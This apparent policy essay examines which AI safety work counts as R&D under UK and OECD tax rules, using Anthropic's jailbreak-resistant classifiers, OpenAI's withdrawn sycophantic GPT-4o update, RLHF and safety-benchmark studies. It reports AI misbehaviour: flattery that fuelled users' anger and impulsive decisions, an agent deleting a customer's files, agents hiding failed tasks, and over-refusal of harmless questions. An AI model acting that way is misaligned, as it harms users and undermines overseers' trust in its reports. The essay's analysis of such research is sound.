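| Stage | Cost | R&D? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a method that blocks dangerous answers but few harmless ones | £2m | Yes | No expert could readily say how to do it |
| Building and testing prototypes | £3m | Yes | The results change the design |
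| Full-scale trial that leads to a redesign | £1m | Yes | The trial answers a question that smaller tests left open |
| Integration into the product | £2m | No | Engineers connect the filter by known methods |
| A year's operation and monitoring | £1.5m | No | The filter is in ordinary use |
| A new fix after release | £0.5m | Yes | The problem takes new research, so this is feedback R&D |

Under the rules, £6.5 million of the £10 million project counts as R&D, although all of the spending serves safety. A 25 percent credit like ARI's would pay £1.625 million on the R&D, compared with £2.5 million if it covered the whole project.

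Anthropic's filters for its Claude models went through similar stages. The company trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early prototype resisted attack but refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computing power to be practical. Under the UK rules, the R&D would not have ended there, because the prototype lacked characteristics the final product needed. An improved version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, too little to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased the computing power required by 23.7 percent.

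In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try to defeat the filter for a week, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Anthropic left the filter unchanged during the trial but planned to use the findings in later versions. In May it deployed the filter with Claude Opus 4, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI processors.

Whether such a trial counts should not depend on its result. The OECD's wording includes a trial if further design and engineering follow, which could be read as excluding a trial that succeeds. On that reading, if the hypothetical filter had passed its £1 million trial at the first attempt, there would have been no redesign and the company would have lost the relief on that sum. HMRC avoids this by looking at the purpose of the test. If the engineers had a real doubt that only a full-scale trial could settle, and would have changed the design in response,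 the £1 million should count whether or not the filter passed.

Some of the £2 million for integration may also count as R&D. If the filter works on its own but makes the chatbot unusably slow, and known techniques don't help, the work on that problem can qualify as an R&D project within the ordinary one. HMRC expects the company to divide the cost, so if an engineer spends half her day on the problem, the company includes half of that day's pay in its claim.

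Anthropic continued its research after deploying the first filter. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an intermediate design that was harder to defeat but increased computing needs by 50 percent. The company then added a first check that uses little compute, screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on the system, reports a 40-fold reduction in compute from the intermediate design. The final version adds about 1 percent to the compute needed to run the model, and over a month of real traffic it refused 0.05 percent of harmless questions.

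A company that spends £100 million a year on computing to answer its users would pay £23.7 million a year to run the first filter and about £1 million to run the second. Neither sum counts as R&D, but the research that saves £22.7 million a year can. Counting that research gives companies a useful incentive to make safeguards cheaper, since they are less likely to switch off a safeguard that costs them little. But it doesn't help a company that has to run an expensive safeguard until somebody invents a cheaper one. According to *Exstill*, for example, OpenAI monitors every use of tools by its GPT-6 Astra model outside the company and says this has a significant computing cost.

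### Safety work that does not count

Some of the most useful safety work is doing known things reliably, but the OECD excludes routine tests from R&D even if research staff carry them out. A developer that runs the same tests for dangerous chemical knowledge on each new model can see whether the danger is growing, but the repetition that makes the results comparable also makes the tests routine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for how AI companies report their chemical and biological evaluations. As developers adopt such common procedures, they will find it harder to present running an evaluation as research.

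The OECD also excludes routine compliance with inspections, standards and regulations, so preparing the documents that a safety law requires is not R&D. But a law can create a need for research. In one of HMRC's examples, a company builds a caravan from existing materials, then finds that the usual fireproofing will not meet new rules in its target market. No suitable method exists, so the work to invent one qualifies as R&D, though the rest of the work on the caravan does not. The same reasoning would apply if a law required developers to be able to stop any AI agent within a second, and nobody knew how to do that safely while the agent was moving money.

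Monitoring a released model is ordinary operation, and the OECD excludes data collection unless it is an integral part of R&D. HMRC gives the example of a sports team whose nutritionist studies how players recover. Fitting the players with monitoring devices and organising the data qualify as R&D, but the training session does not, because it would have happened anyway. Similarly, a company could claim R&D tax relief for extracting and sorting a month of its agents' logs for a planned study of how the agents hide failed tasks, but not for the monitoring system that recorded the logs.

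Incident response usually falls under trouble-shooting. When an AI agent starts deleting a customer's files, engineers stop it, cancel its passwords and restore the files from a backup. This may prevent more harm in an hour than a research project does in a year, but it isn't research because the engineers use methods they already know.

The OECD lists original encryption and security techniques among its examples of R&D, but excludes the use of standard ones. A developer that uses standard encryption to protect its model from theft therefore cannot count that work as R&D, even though it helps keep the model from thieves who could remove its safeguards.

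These exclusions are defensible even for a safety subsidy. Companies already have commercial reasons to respond to incidents and protect their models, so much of the money would pay for work they would do anyway, and a government can make basic tests and monitoring compulsory without paying for them. But if a new test qualifies for relief and repeating an old one doesn't, a safety team with a fixed budget has a reason to invent another test, even when the public would learn more from running the old one on a new model.

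### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. Users found that the model flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's response included both troubleshooting and work that could qualify as feedback R&D.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and monitored its use over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. All of this was trouble-shooting. The engineers had to act quickly and carefully, but they already knew that the old version behaved better and how to restore it.

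Finding out why the update had gone wrong, by contrast, could count as R&D. OpenAI had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. If experts could not readily have worked out how the changes would interact, a planned study of the interaction would be feedback R&D and would resemble work on system uncertainty under the UK Guidelines.

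OpenAI's pre-release tests had not prevented the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests was specifically for sycophancy. The company was, however, researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model.

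After the withdrawal, OpenAI set out to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. Choosing an existing test and connecting it to the release system would be product engineering, but devising a reliable way to tell flattery from deserved praise could be research. The UK Guidelines also allow research into new testing methods to count as a supporting activity of a qualifying project. Once the test works, running it before every release is routine.

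OpenAI also decided to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even if other measurements look good. That decision may protect users more than any new test, because the company released the update even though some testers had noticed the problem. But it is a management decision, which no definition of research could include.

### Drug trials as a model for tests before release

The manual has one convention, for drug trials, that could bring more safety testing into R&D. Companies test a new drug on people in four phases. As HMRC's *CIRD81920* describes them, phase 1 establishes safe doses, usually in a few healthy volunteers, and phase 2 tests a few patients for a first sign that the drug works. Phase 3 compares the drug's effects in many patients, and phase 4 monitors the drug after a regulator licenses it. In paragraph 2.61, the OECD lets statisticians treat the first three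 phases as R&D for international comparison. Phase 4 counts only if it leads to a further scientific or technological advance.

A government could adopt a similar convention for frontier models and count all safety tests before release, but count tests after release only if they produced something new. Suppose a developer spent £1 million devising a new test for a model and £3 million running established ones, all before release. Only £1 million might count under the ordinary rules, while all £4 million would count under the convention. With a 25 percent credit, the developer would receive £1 million instead of £250,000.

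There is a good reason to treat tests of frontier models like clinical trials. A phase 3 trial uses well-established methods and is run partly to satisfy a regulator, yet it counts as R&D because nobody knows whether the drug is safe and effective until the trial is over. Regulatory testing doesn't always count, since HMRC excludes six months of it on a medical stent whose prototype has already been shown to work. Developers of frontier models may be closer to the drug company's position than the stent maker's, because they often can't predict a model's dangerous abilities or the side effects of its training.

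Supporters of drug-style regulation for AI add that compulsory testing produces knowledge. The US-based AI Now Institute (2024) argues that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expanded public understanding of how drugs work by making companies invest in research and documentation. Before the FDA existed, much of the drug industry was opaque, as the AI industry is now. This is a strong argument for requiring tests but a weaker one for counting them as R&D, because the knowledge came from what the FDA required and published, not from how statisticians classified the spending.

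The convention for drugs also works partly because someone outside the company checks the trials. In the US, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), the FDA may take up to 30 days to review the plan for each phase before the company can start that phase, and each phase builds on the results of earlier ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes a testing protocol that companies agree with the FDA, with more tests for riskier and more novel products. A statistician or tax inspector can therefore accept "phase 3" as a description of the work without examining the trial design.

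"Pre-release testing" of an AI model has no such fixed meaning. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines tests in which people try to make a model misbehave, and finds that the field lacks common standards for deciding what a result proves. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes drug-style approval, also complains that the AI industry has no clear public standard for what makes a model safe or dangerous. If a tax authority accepted all pre-release testing as R&D, developers could relabel ordinary quality checks as pre-release testing.

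It is also unclear what the trial would test. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) lists the difficulty of defining the product as one reason approval rules fit frontier AI badly. A drug usually keeps the same active ingredient after approval, but OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. If every round of tests on such updates counted as R&D, so would much of a company's regular release work.

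HMRC expects less uncertainty in the development of a generic drug, because the company may only need to show that its copy is equivalent to an existing drug. This reasoning applies less well as a ground for excluding tests of a minor model update, because the update changes the model, while a generic drug keeps the original's active ingredient. The sycophantic GPT-4o shows that such changes can interact in ways that ordinary tests miss.

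A narrower convention could require the developer to commit to a plan before testing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposes registering the categories of harm, how the tests will sample the model's behaviour, the failure rate the tests can detect, and how the results will affect the decision to release the model. The detectable rate matters because a test that finds no failures may be weak evidence of safety. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000, a test with 100 independently chosen questions has about a 90 percent chance of finding no dangerous answers. With 3,000 questions, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

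Even then, it would be safer to copy HMRC's use of the convention than the OECD's. HMRC treats the phases of a drug trial only as a starting point, excludes branding work within them, and looks at what the company actually did. A tax authority could start by presuming that registered tests of a new frontier model are R&D and that tests of a minor update are not. It would have wrongly presumed that tests of the GPT-4o update were not R&D, because OpenAI itself had expected the update to be fairly subtle. But the company could have overturned the presumption by showing that its tests were meant to find out how several changes to training would interact, and that nobody could have predicted the answer.

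## The missing test of safety purpose

Counting every test of a new frontier model as R&D would not direct the money to safety. A company could claim for measuring how well the model writes code as easily as for measuring whether it lies to users. The five criteria have the same gap, because the OECD wants a project to have a recorded purpose but doesn't restrict what that purpose is, and it accepts general objectives as well as specific ones.

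Four pieces of work on the same frontier model show which distinction the criteria can make.

| | Safety purpose | Other purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Research** | Testing an untried way of training the model not to hide its mistakes | Testing an untried way of training the model to solve harder mathematics with the same computing power |
| **Not research** | Putting an established set of questions about chemical weapons to the model | Connecting the model to a customer's calendar by a known method |

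An inspector can use the five criteria to tell research from other work, but not to tell whether the work is for safety. The UK test has the same limit, because an advance in technology can serve any purpose. Writing a second test for safety purpose is difficult because some research serves both safety and other purposes.

### Training from human feedback

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Engineers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Some of the researchers who developed RLHF saw it as alignment work, a step towards AI systems that do what people want. It also helped turn models that only continued text into chatbots that companies could sell.

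Christiano (2023), who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, defended the method in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* about two months after ChatGPT launched. He argued that it is hard to make progress on the deeper problems of alignment before anyone has built the basic solution, because until then researchers can only speculate about how it will fail. He added that more ambitious proposals also need a model that learns from expensive human judgements.

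Critics objected that RLHF makes AI systems more useful and profitable, and so brings dangerous capabilities closer. They also worried that it trains away the visible signs of a problem without fixing it. Christiano replied to the first objection that imitating good sample answers works nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. His "wild guess" was that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* thought the effect was far larger, crediting RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and comparing the launch to an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities research. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models already were.

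Neither side doubted that RLHF was research. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI systems on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so the outcome was uncertain even to experts. The two sides disagreed about its effect on the world, which a tax inspector could not determine because it depends on what the AI industry would have done without RLHF.

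An inspector could more easily find out what the researchers were trying to do, but would have to ask again for each project. The user ratings used in OpenAI's sycophantic update, for example, were also human feedback, and appear to have made the flattery worse. Christiano himself does not regard all RLHF work as alignment research. He wants researchers to justify a project by arguing that it helps address an important failure, and a tax authority could ask for the same justification.

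### Measured safety gains

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily measurements of model safety can mislead. The title refers to presenting improvements in capabilities as advances in safety. A government that funds work because it makes models measurably safer may therefore still face arguments about the work's purpose.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics problems and medical questions, and rescaled the scores on each test to the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. This combination, which they called the capabilities score, accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the scores.

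Next, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by results on each safety benchmark (a standard test of some safety property), and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they have no consistent relationship, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. In the selection below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

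| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI systems) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
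| Human Jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests that people have disguised | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity part | Lacking knowledge that could help with cyberattacks | −0.86 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capabilities. A company could improve its scores on these benchmarks just by training a larger model. The result for MT-Bench is also relevant to the dispute about RLHF. People prefer answers from more capable models, so a benchmark of human preferences cannot show whether a model has become safer or only more capable.

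The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, on which lower is better and which has two parts:

Brier score = E[(P − C)²] + E[P(1 − P)]

Here C is the model's stated confidence, P is the share of its answers that are right at that confidence, and E means the average. The first part is the calibration error. The second is small when the model is highly accurate. A model that is always 60 percent sure and right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is always 90 percent sure and right 90 percent of the time is also perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0.09. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between accuracy and performance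 on the Brier score, but only 0.20 when they measured the calibration error alone.

A credit for measured safety gains could therefore subsidise a larger model because it repeats fewer misconceptions. It could also refuse money to a team that removed much of a new model's knowledge of cyberattacks, if the model was so much more capable than the previous one that it still scored worse. It would pay nothing for failed safety research, although the Frascati definition deliberately includes failures.

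The study does not show that half of safety research is capabilities research. Ren and colleagues compared different models, while a safety team usually compares one model before and after applying a method. They accept that the Brier score may work for such comparisons. They doubt that a norm of holding the model constant would last, because researchers have dropped similar norms before. But a tax authority could make holding the model constant a condition of the credit. The study also left out transparency, anomaly detection and hidden triggers in models, which lacked well-established benchmarks. A low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good, since a test that measured nothing would have one too.

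The models in the 2024 study are now old, but later researchers have found similar problems in newer ones. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Models' rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related, in some cases inversely, to their capability rankings than to their rankings on other benchmarks with the same label. In one test of bias, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or merely because it reasons badly. Accuracy on this test was more closely related to results on reasoning benchmarks than to results on other bias benchmarks. The main patterns held for models released both before and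 after October 2024.

Desai and colleagues found a clearer distinction between capability and the tendency to refuse requests, but models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which analyses 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, likewise places a benchmark of excessive refusal at the opposite end of a scale from three other benchmarks. The eight benchmarks reflected three separate abilities, so a tax authority would have no single quantity called safety to tell companies to increase.

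For AI agents, the relationship between safety and capability depends heavily on the measure. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between users' ratings of models' general quality and the models' safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack or misbehave more on their own.

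In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that even the scoring of a single benchmark could change how closely its results tracked general knowledge. In the benchmark, models judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Their scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge when Wang and colleagues gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they counted only the safe records that a model recognised as safe. On the benchmark's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models, all of which could tell the two kinds of record apart to some degree.

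Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A company that could choose both the benchmark and the comparison models would have a good chance of finding a safety gain to report. Benchmark results can still support a claim, but the tax authority would first need to know what the company was trying to improve.

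### Fields, directions and objectives

The OECD also sorts research by subject and aim, separately from the five criteria. Its six broad fields and roughly 40 narrower ones do not include AI safety. Research on making a model more honest or making it faster would normally come under computer and information sciences, while an experiment on persuasion might count as psychology.

The OECD sorts fields of research mainly by content, but it defines the medical and agricultural sciences by their application to human health and farming. It could define a field of AI safety this way too, and it expects to keep revising its list of fields. But it does not recommend that countries divide business R&D by field, partly because companies seldom keep records that way and experimental development often combines several fields.

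"Oriented basic research" comes closer to a test of purpose. It has no specific use in view, but people carry it out expecting it to help solve recognised or expected problems. The OECD's example is research into energy-saving technologies. The description also fits much interpretability research, which may help people detect deception and can begin long before anyone has designed a detector. But the category covers only basic research, while most company claims are for experimental development. The problem also doesn't have to concern safety. A company could say that its research was oriented towards the high cost of training large models.

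The most useful of the three is the classification of government research budgets by socio-economic objective. The OECD lists 14 objectives, including health, energy, defence and the environment, but not AI safety. The environment objective covers research on detecting, preventing and eliminating pollution. A similar objective for AI could cover research on detecting and preventing harm from AI systems. It would exclude a new method for solving harder mathematics problems, even a highly original one.

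When a project has several objectives, the OECD classifies it by the primary one. If a defence ministry pays for research on fuel cells to power remote military posts, the work draws on engineering and concerns energy, but its primary objective is defence. An inspector applying this rule to RLHF would ask why the company paid for the project and ignore the name of the technique. A project to find out whether human judgements could steer an AI system away from harmful behaviour might have safety as its primary objective, but a project to increase subscription renewals would not, even if it used identical training software.

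The rule works in budget statistics because the government is the funder whose objective counts, and it saves no tax by choosing one heading over another. In a claim for a safety credit, the funder is usually the company, and the objective it states affects its tax bill. The OECD does not generally recommend classifying business R&D by objective, because companies are unlikely to think of it in those terms. But it says that collecting this information could be relevant in countries whose policies try to steer business research towards particular goals, and a safety credit would be such a policy.

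A tax authority could therefore adopt the rule if it also required evidence from when the company approved the project. The company would name the failure it wanted to prevent, explain how the new knowledge would help, and disclose any expected commercial use. The inspector could then ask what result would have counted as success. If the answer was higher user ratings, the inspector should give little weight to a paragraph about alignment at the top of the proposal.

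This would still not exclude safety research that speeds up capabilities as a side effect. Early RLHF research could qualify based on evidence of its developers' aims, even if the critic was right about the $10 billion. A government that considers such side effects serious could exclude certain kinds of work by name, but it should not expect an inspector to estimate the side effects of each project.

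### What the eight areas would admit

Each of the eight areas in ARI's proposal describes useful work but, read literally, would also include work that is routine or whose main purpose is not safety.

| Area in the memo | What it covers | What else a company could claim for |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | Oversight frameworks and risk management | Writing an ordinary risk policy |
| AI security | Protection against attacks and unauthorised access | Installing a standard login system |
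| AI safety | Robustness and fail-safe mechanisms | Making a chatbot cope with spelling mistakes |
| Bias and fairness | Finding and reducing discriminatory outcomes | Running a published bias test |
| AI alignment | Bringing AI systems into line with human values | Training a chatbot on customers' ratings |
| Transparency | Interpretability and explanations | Adding a standard chart that explains credit decisions |
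| Data privacy | Methods that preserve privacy | Removing names from customer records |
| Human-AI collaboration | Effective ways for people and AI to interact | Designing a more productive coding assistant |

Adding the five criteria would exclude the risk policy, the login system, the published test, the standard chart and the removal of names, as long as the company used known methods. The other three would still qualify if experts did not know how to get the results. A coding assistant that predicts what a programmer wants to do next could require years of original research, and it would fit easily under human-AI collaboration. If it worked, it could also speed up the development of more capable models.

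The list may also be too narrow. None of the areas clearly covers research on whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon. A company might present such work as risk management or robustness research, but neither term naturally describes an experiment on what a novice can do with a model's help. Officials could add a ninth area, but they would probably have to add more as new dangers appeared. A general test of whether the research aims to prevent harm from AI systems would need fewer amendments, and the eight areas could serve as examples.

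### Is a purpose test worth the trouble?

There is a reasonable case for leaving out a purpose test. Safety research can already qualify for ordinary research tax relief if it meets the legal definition. With a single rate for all research, nobody has to decide whether RLHF is alignment work or product improvement. A purpose test would add paperwork for companies and require inspectors to defend another judgement. Much of the money might also go to research that companies would have done anyway.

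A tax credit would also give companies a reason to relabel projects as safety research, as grants do for researchers. Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the causes of safetywashing, because researchers can describe capabilities work in terms of safety to appeal to a funder. They also observe that people tend to accept work as safety research when it comes from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher, so companies might move a few engineers into the safety department to qualify.

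Ordinary R&D tax relief does little to change what a company chooses to study. If the relief is worth 20 percent of spending, a £1 million project on honesty and a £1 million project on harder mathematics would each cost the company £800,000, so the relief gives it no reason to prefer the honesty project. An additional 25 percent safety credit would reduce the cost of that project to £550,000. The £250,000 difference would encourage companies to do more safety research, but also to argue that borderline projects have a safety purpose.

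A government that only wants more research should therefore leave purpose out of its test. A government has to test for purpose if it wants a larger share of research to go to safety, but it can limit disputes by applying that test only to projects that have already qualified as research, and only to decide whether they get the additional credit. A company that failed the purpose test would still receive the ordinary relief, so it would have less to gain from an appeal than if it had lost both.

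## How consistently the tests are applied

Companies already appeal over whether their work is research. In the UK, these appeals go to the First-tier Tribunal, an independent body that hears tax cases. Its decisions are the best public record of how officials and judges apply the same definition to the same work. Judges and officials sometimes disagree. In 2024, for example, the tribunal allowed a claim for an AI system that HMRC, the tax authority, had praised but refused to treat as R&D.

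### An "impressive" product

Banks must check who their new clients are and how likely they are to be laundering money. Get Onbord Ltd tried to automate these checks. According to ICAEW's *Software company wins R&D tax relief case* (2024), the company wanted an AI system that would analyse new clients better than people could while meeting every legal requirement.

HMRC refused the claim because it thought any competent professional could have used existing open-source code and AI tools as the company had. In *Get Onbord Ltd*, Haslehurst quotes a letter in which the officer called the product "impressive" but said the technologies behind it were readily deducible.

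The tribunal disagreed. It accepted that programmers routinely build on existing code, and held that a project can be R&D even if some of its components are not new. The DSIT Guidelines count an appreciable improvement to an existing process as R&D, which would make no sense if they also required complete novelty. The judges asked whether the development as a whole was routine, and decided it was not.

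The company's main evidence came from Mr Cahill, a former director who had no formal software qualification but had written code and built models for investment banks for more than 25 years. According to Ross Martin, a tax information service, Cahill argued that no bank he knew of had such a system, and that he would not have spent years on something anyone could easily do. The tribunal was disappointed that the company's software engineer did not give evidence.

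HMRC had nobody to contradict him. The officer in charge had no experience of technology and had never handled a software claim before. He had consulted HMRC's in-house software team, but did not know whether its members understood client checks in finance. The tribunal found the officer honest but said his evidence was "of no real help".

The decision therefore rests on one expert, who came from the company making the claim. An engineer from a bank might have told the judges that the system was less original than Mr Cahill believed. Haslehurst, who advises companies on such disputes, argues that once a claimant has given a reasonable explanation, HMRC must produce evidence against it. If so, a claim can succeed because the work was research or because HMRC sent the wrong witness, and the result doesn't show which.

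First-tier Tribunal decisions set no precedent, so another panel could judge a similar system differently. ICAEW noted in September 2024 that HMRC might still appeal to the Upper Tribunal, whose rulings bind the First-tier Tribunal.

### Claims without an expert

Flame Tree, a publisher, turned its archive of old books into an online collection that customers could search. It claimed tax relief on £205,111 of spending, which cut its tax bill by £50,662. According to the First-tier Tribunal's decision in *Flame Tree Publishing Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), an outside firm did all the programming, and Flame Tree left that firm's fees out of the claim. The claim included half of the owner's working time and 30 percent of the art director's.

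The owner had read a lot about computing and gone to trade shows. When the tribunal asked whether other businesses had already used the same audio format in a similar way, he said "probably". The judges accepted that he was an expert in publishing but not in software, so he could not establish what a software expert would have found difficult. They also rejected the costs, because nobody had recorded any hours and they did not believe that a man running a company had spent half his time on one project.

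Neither he nor Mr Cahill had a formal qualification in software. Unlike him, Mr Cahill could explain in detail how his system worked, and the Get Onbord panel contrasted the case with Flame Tree on this point. The two decisions are consistent, at least on the law.

Beer Express, a drinks wholesaler, is a harder comparison because one of its four projects also used AI. That project was software to forecast demand and keep the right amount of stock in the company's depots. The others were a lager recipe, a plan to sell existing drinks in a new form under a new brand, and a website with delivery and stock software. In *Beer Express Ltd v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal described the owner as truthful, but he had no background in software and could not say whether the forecasting program was "any better than the next guy". The former shareholder who had worked on it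 had retired to India and did not give evidence. The tribunal gave no weight to the technical reports, which had been written by advisers the owner could no longer reach.

The company lost because it had not proved that its forecasting software was more than routine, not because the judges found that it was routine. The right witness might have changed that result, just as Get Onbord might have lost without Mr Cahill. The decisions therefore show that tribunals are fairly consistent about the evidence they expect, but they are a much weaker guide to whether two panels would classify the same work in the same way.

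Delay makes this worse. Beer Express's first claim covered the year to June 2020, and the hearing took place in April 2026. In that time, a small AI safety company could easily lose the only researcher who understood an experiment.

Tanglewood, which runs care homes, lost for a similar reason despite having done something more like research. During the Covid-19 pandemic it developed infection-control procedures and refined them as it monitored the results, and it claimed for just over £380,000 of spending. HaysMac's *Tanglewood Care Services v HMRC* (2026) reports that the tribunal accepted this as a genuine project and rejected part of HMRC's reasoning as too narrow. Both an advance in capability and uncertainty about how to combine known procedures can qualify. But the tribunal held that Tanglewood was mostly solving its own management problems, and the company employed nobody in epidemiology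 or infection control who could say what was already known.

A company that reorganises how its staff respond to misbehaving AI agents could have the same difficulty. The people on duty may know best which procedures work, but not know whether their discovery would be new to researchers elsewhere.

The boundary was clearer in M&C Educational Training Services, which the tribunal decided in December 2025. The company taught metallurgy through an online platform. According to KPMG's *UK* (2026), it lost because it was spreading existing scientific knowledge rather than adding to it. A company that trains engineers in established safety methods would presumably lose for the same reason.

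### What counts as an error

Few disputes reach a tribunal. HMRC estimates how often claims are wrong by checking in detail a representative sample of those from small and medium-sized companies (*Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024*, 2024). Its ordinary checks cannot be used for this estimate because officers choose claims that already look risky.

Based on its first random enquiries, HMRC raised its estimate of error and fraud in R&D tax relief for 2020–21 from £336 million to £1.13 billion, according to the Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023). TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error in R&D tax* (2023) reports that the estimate for the smaller companies' scheme rose from 5.5 to 24.4 percent of the money claimed.

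The rate has since fallen. The table combines HMRC's 2024 report with its accounts for 2025–26.

| Year | All R&D relief | Schemes for smaller companies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 16.7% | 24.4% | Estimate |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | 25.8% | Estimate |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% | 14.7% | Estimate |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | 11.1% | Estimate |
| 2024–25 | 5.3% | 11.0% | Projection |
| 2025–26 | 5.3% | 11.0% | Projection |

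HMRC estimates error and fraud at £493 million for 2023–24, the latest year with results from random enquiries, but the true figure could be from £297 million to £860 million. The £475 million for 2025–26 is a projection from those results, and HMRC calls the projection illustrative.

Part of this money went to work that was not R&D, and part to real R&D projects whose claims contained mistakes. HMRC found that about half of smaller companies' claims for 2021–22 were wrong at least in part, and 30 percent were wrong in full. According to NotLtd's *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud*, the full refusals were made because no qualifying R&D had taken place. So roughly three claims in ten contained no research, and another two in ten contained some research along with other faults. These are shares of claims, not money, so they don't show how much of the total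 went to each group. Some of the partial faults also concern what counts as research, since a common mistake is to include spending on activities outside the qualifying project.

Most of the wrong claims were probably not dishonest. Tax Policy Associates' *The UK has lost up to £10bn in the R&D tax relief* (2024) cites HMRC's finding that 10 percent of claims for 2020–21, accounting for 5 percent of the value claimed, were fraudulent.

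"Error" here means that HMRC disagreed with the company. HMRC had classed Get Onbord's claim as an error until the tribunal allowed it. Companies settled 89 percent of HMRC's ordinary checks by agreement in 2023–24, but this may not mean that the officers were usually right. A check took 246 days on average, and a restaurant that has received £4,000 for developing recipes would lose money by spending more than that on an appeal, even if its claim was valid.

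HMRC's internal reviews are slightly better evidence. In 2023–24, review teams independent of the officers who made the decisions finished 251 R&D cases. They upheld 214 decisions, changed 33 and cancelled fewer than five. Agreement was high, but the reviewers knew the first officer's conclusion and worked for the same organisation.

A proper test of consistency would have two officers assess the same files without knowing each other's answers, and would account for agreement by chance. If each officer approved 80 percent of claims at random, they would still agree on 68 percent of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so an agreement rate of 75 percent would be weak evidence of consistency.

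The figures for large companies matter most for frontier AI, but they should be read with even more caution. HMRC estimates that only 1.3 percent of the money large businesses claimed in 2023–24 was wrongly claimed. A low rate is reasonable to expect, because large companies can afford better advice and HMRC reviews all their claims. But the estimate comes from a desk-based review, not random enquiries, and the rate for smaller companies also looked low until HMRC started opening claims at random.

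### Two totals for the same research

Another sign of trouble came in 2021, when the Treasury reported that companies had claimed tax relief on more R&D spending than the national survey's total for business R&D. In 2022 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) concluded that its survey had under-represented small businesses and raised its estimate for 2020 by more than half, which closed most of the gap.

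The tax claims also contained errors, and they were least reliable among smaller companies, where the ONS had found its missing research. In the following year, HMRC found through random enquiries that about a quarter of the money in smaller companies' claims had been wrongly claimed.

Both findings can be true, and the two totals are not independent checks on each other. If a finance director believes that recipe development is R&D, they will report it to both the tax authority and the statisticians, and the two figures will agree.

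### Ordinary spending with a new label

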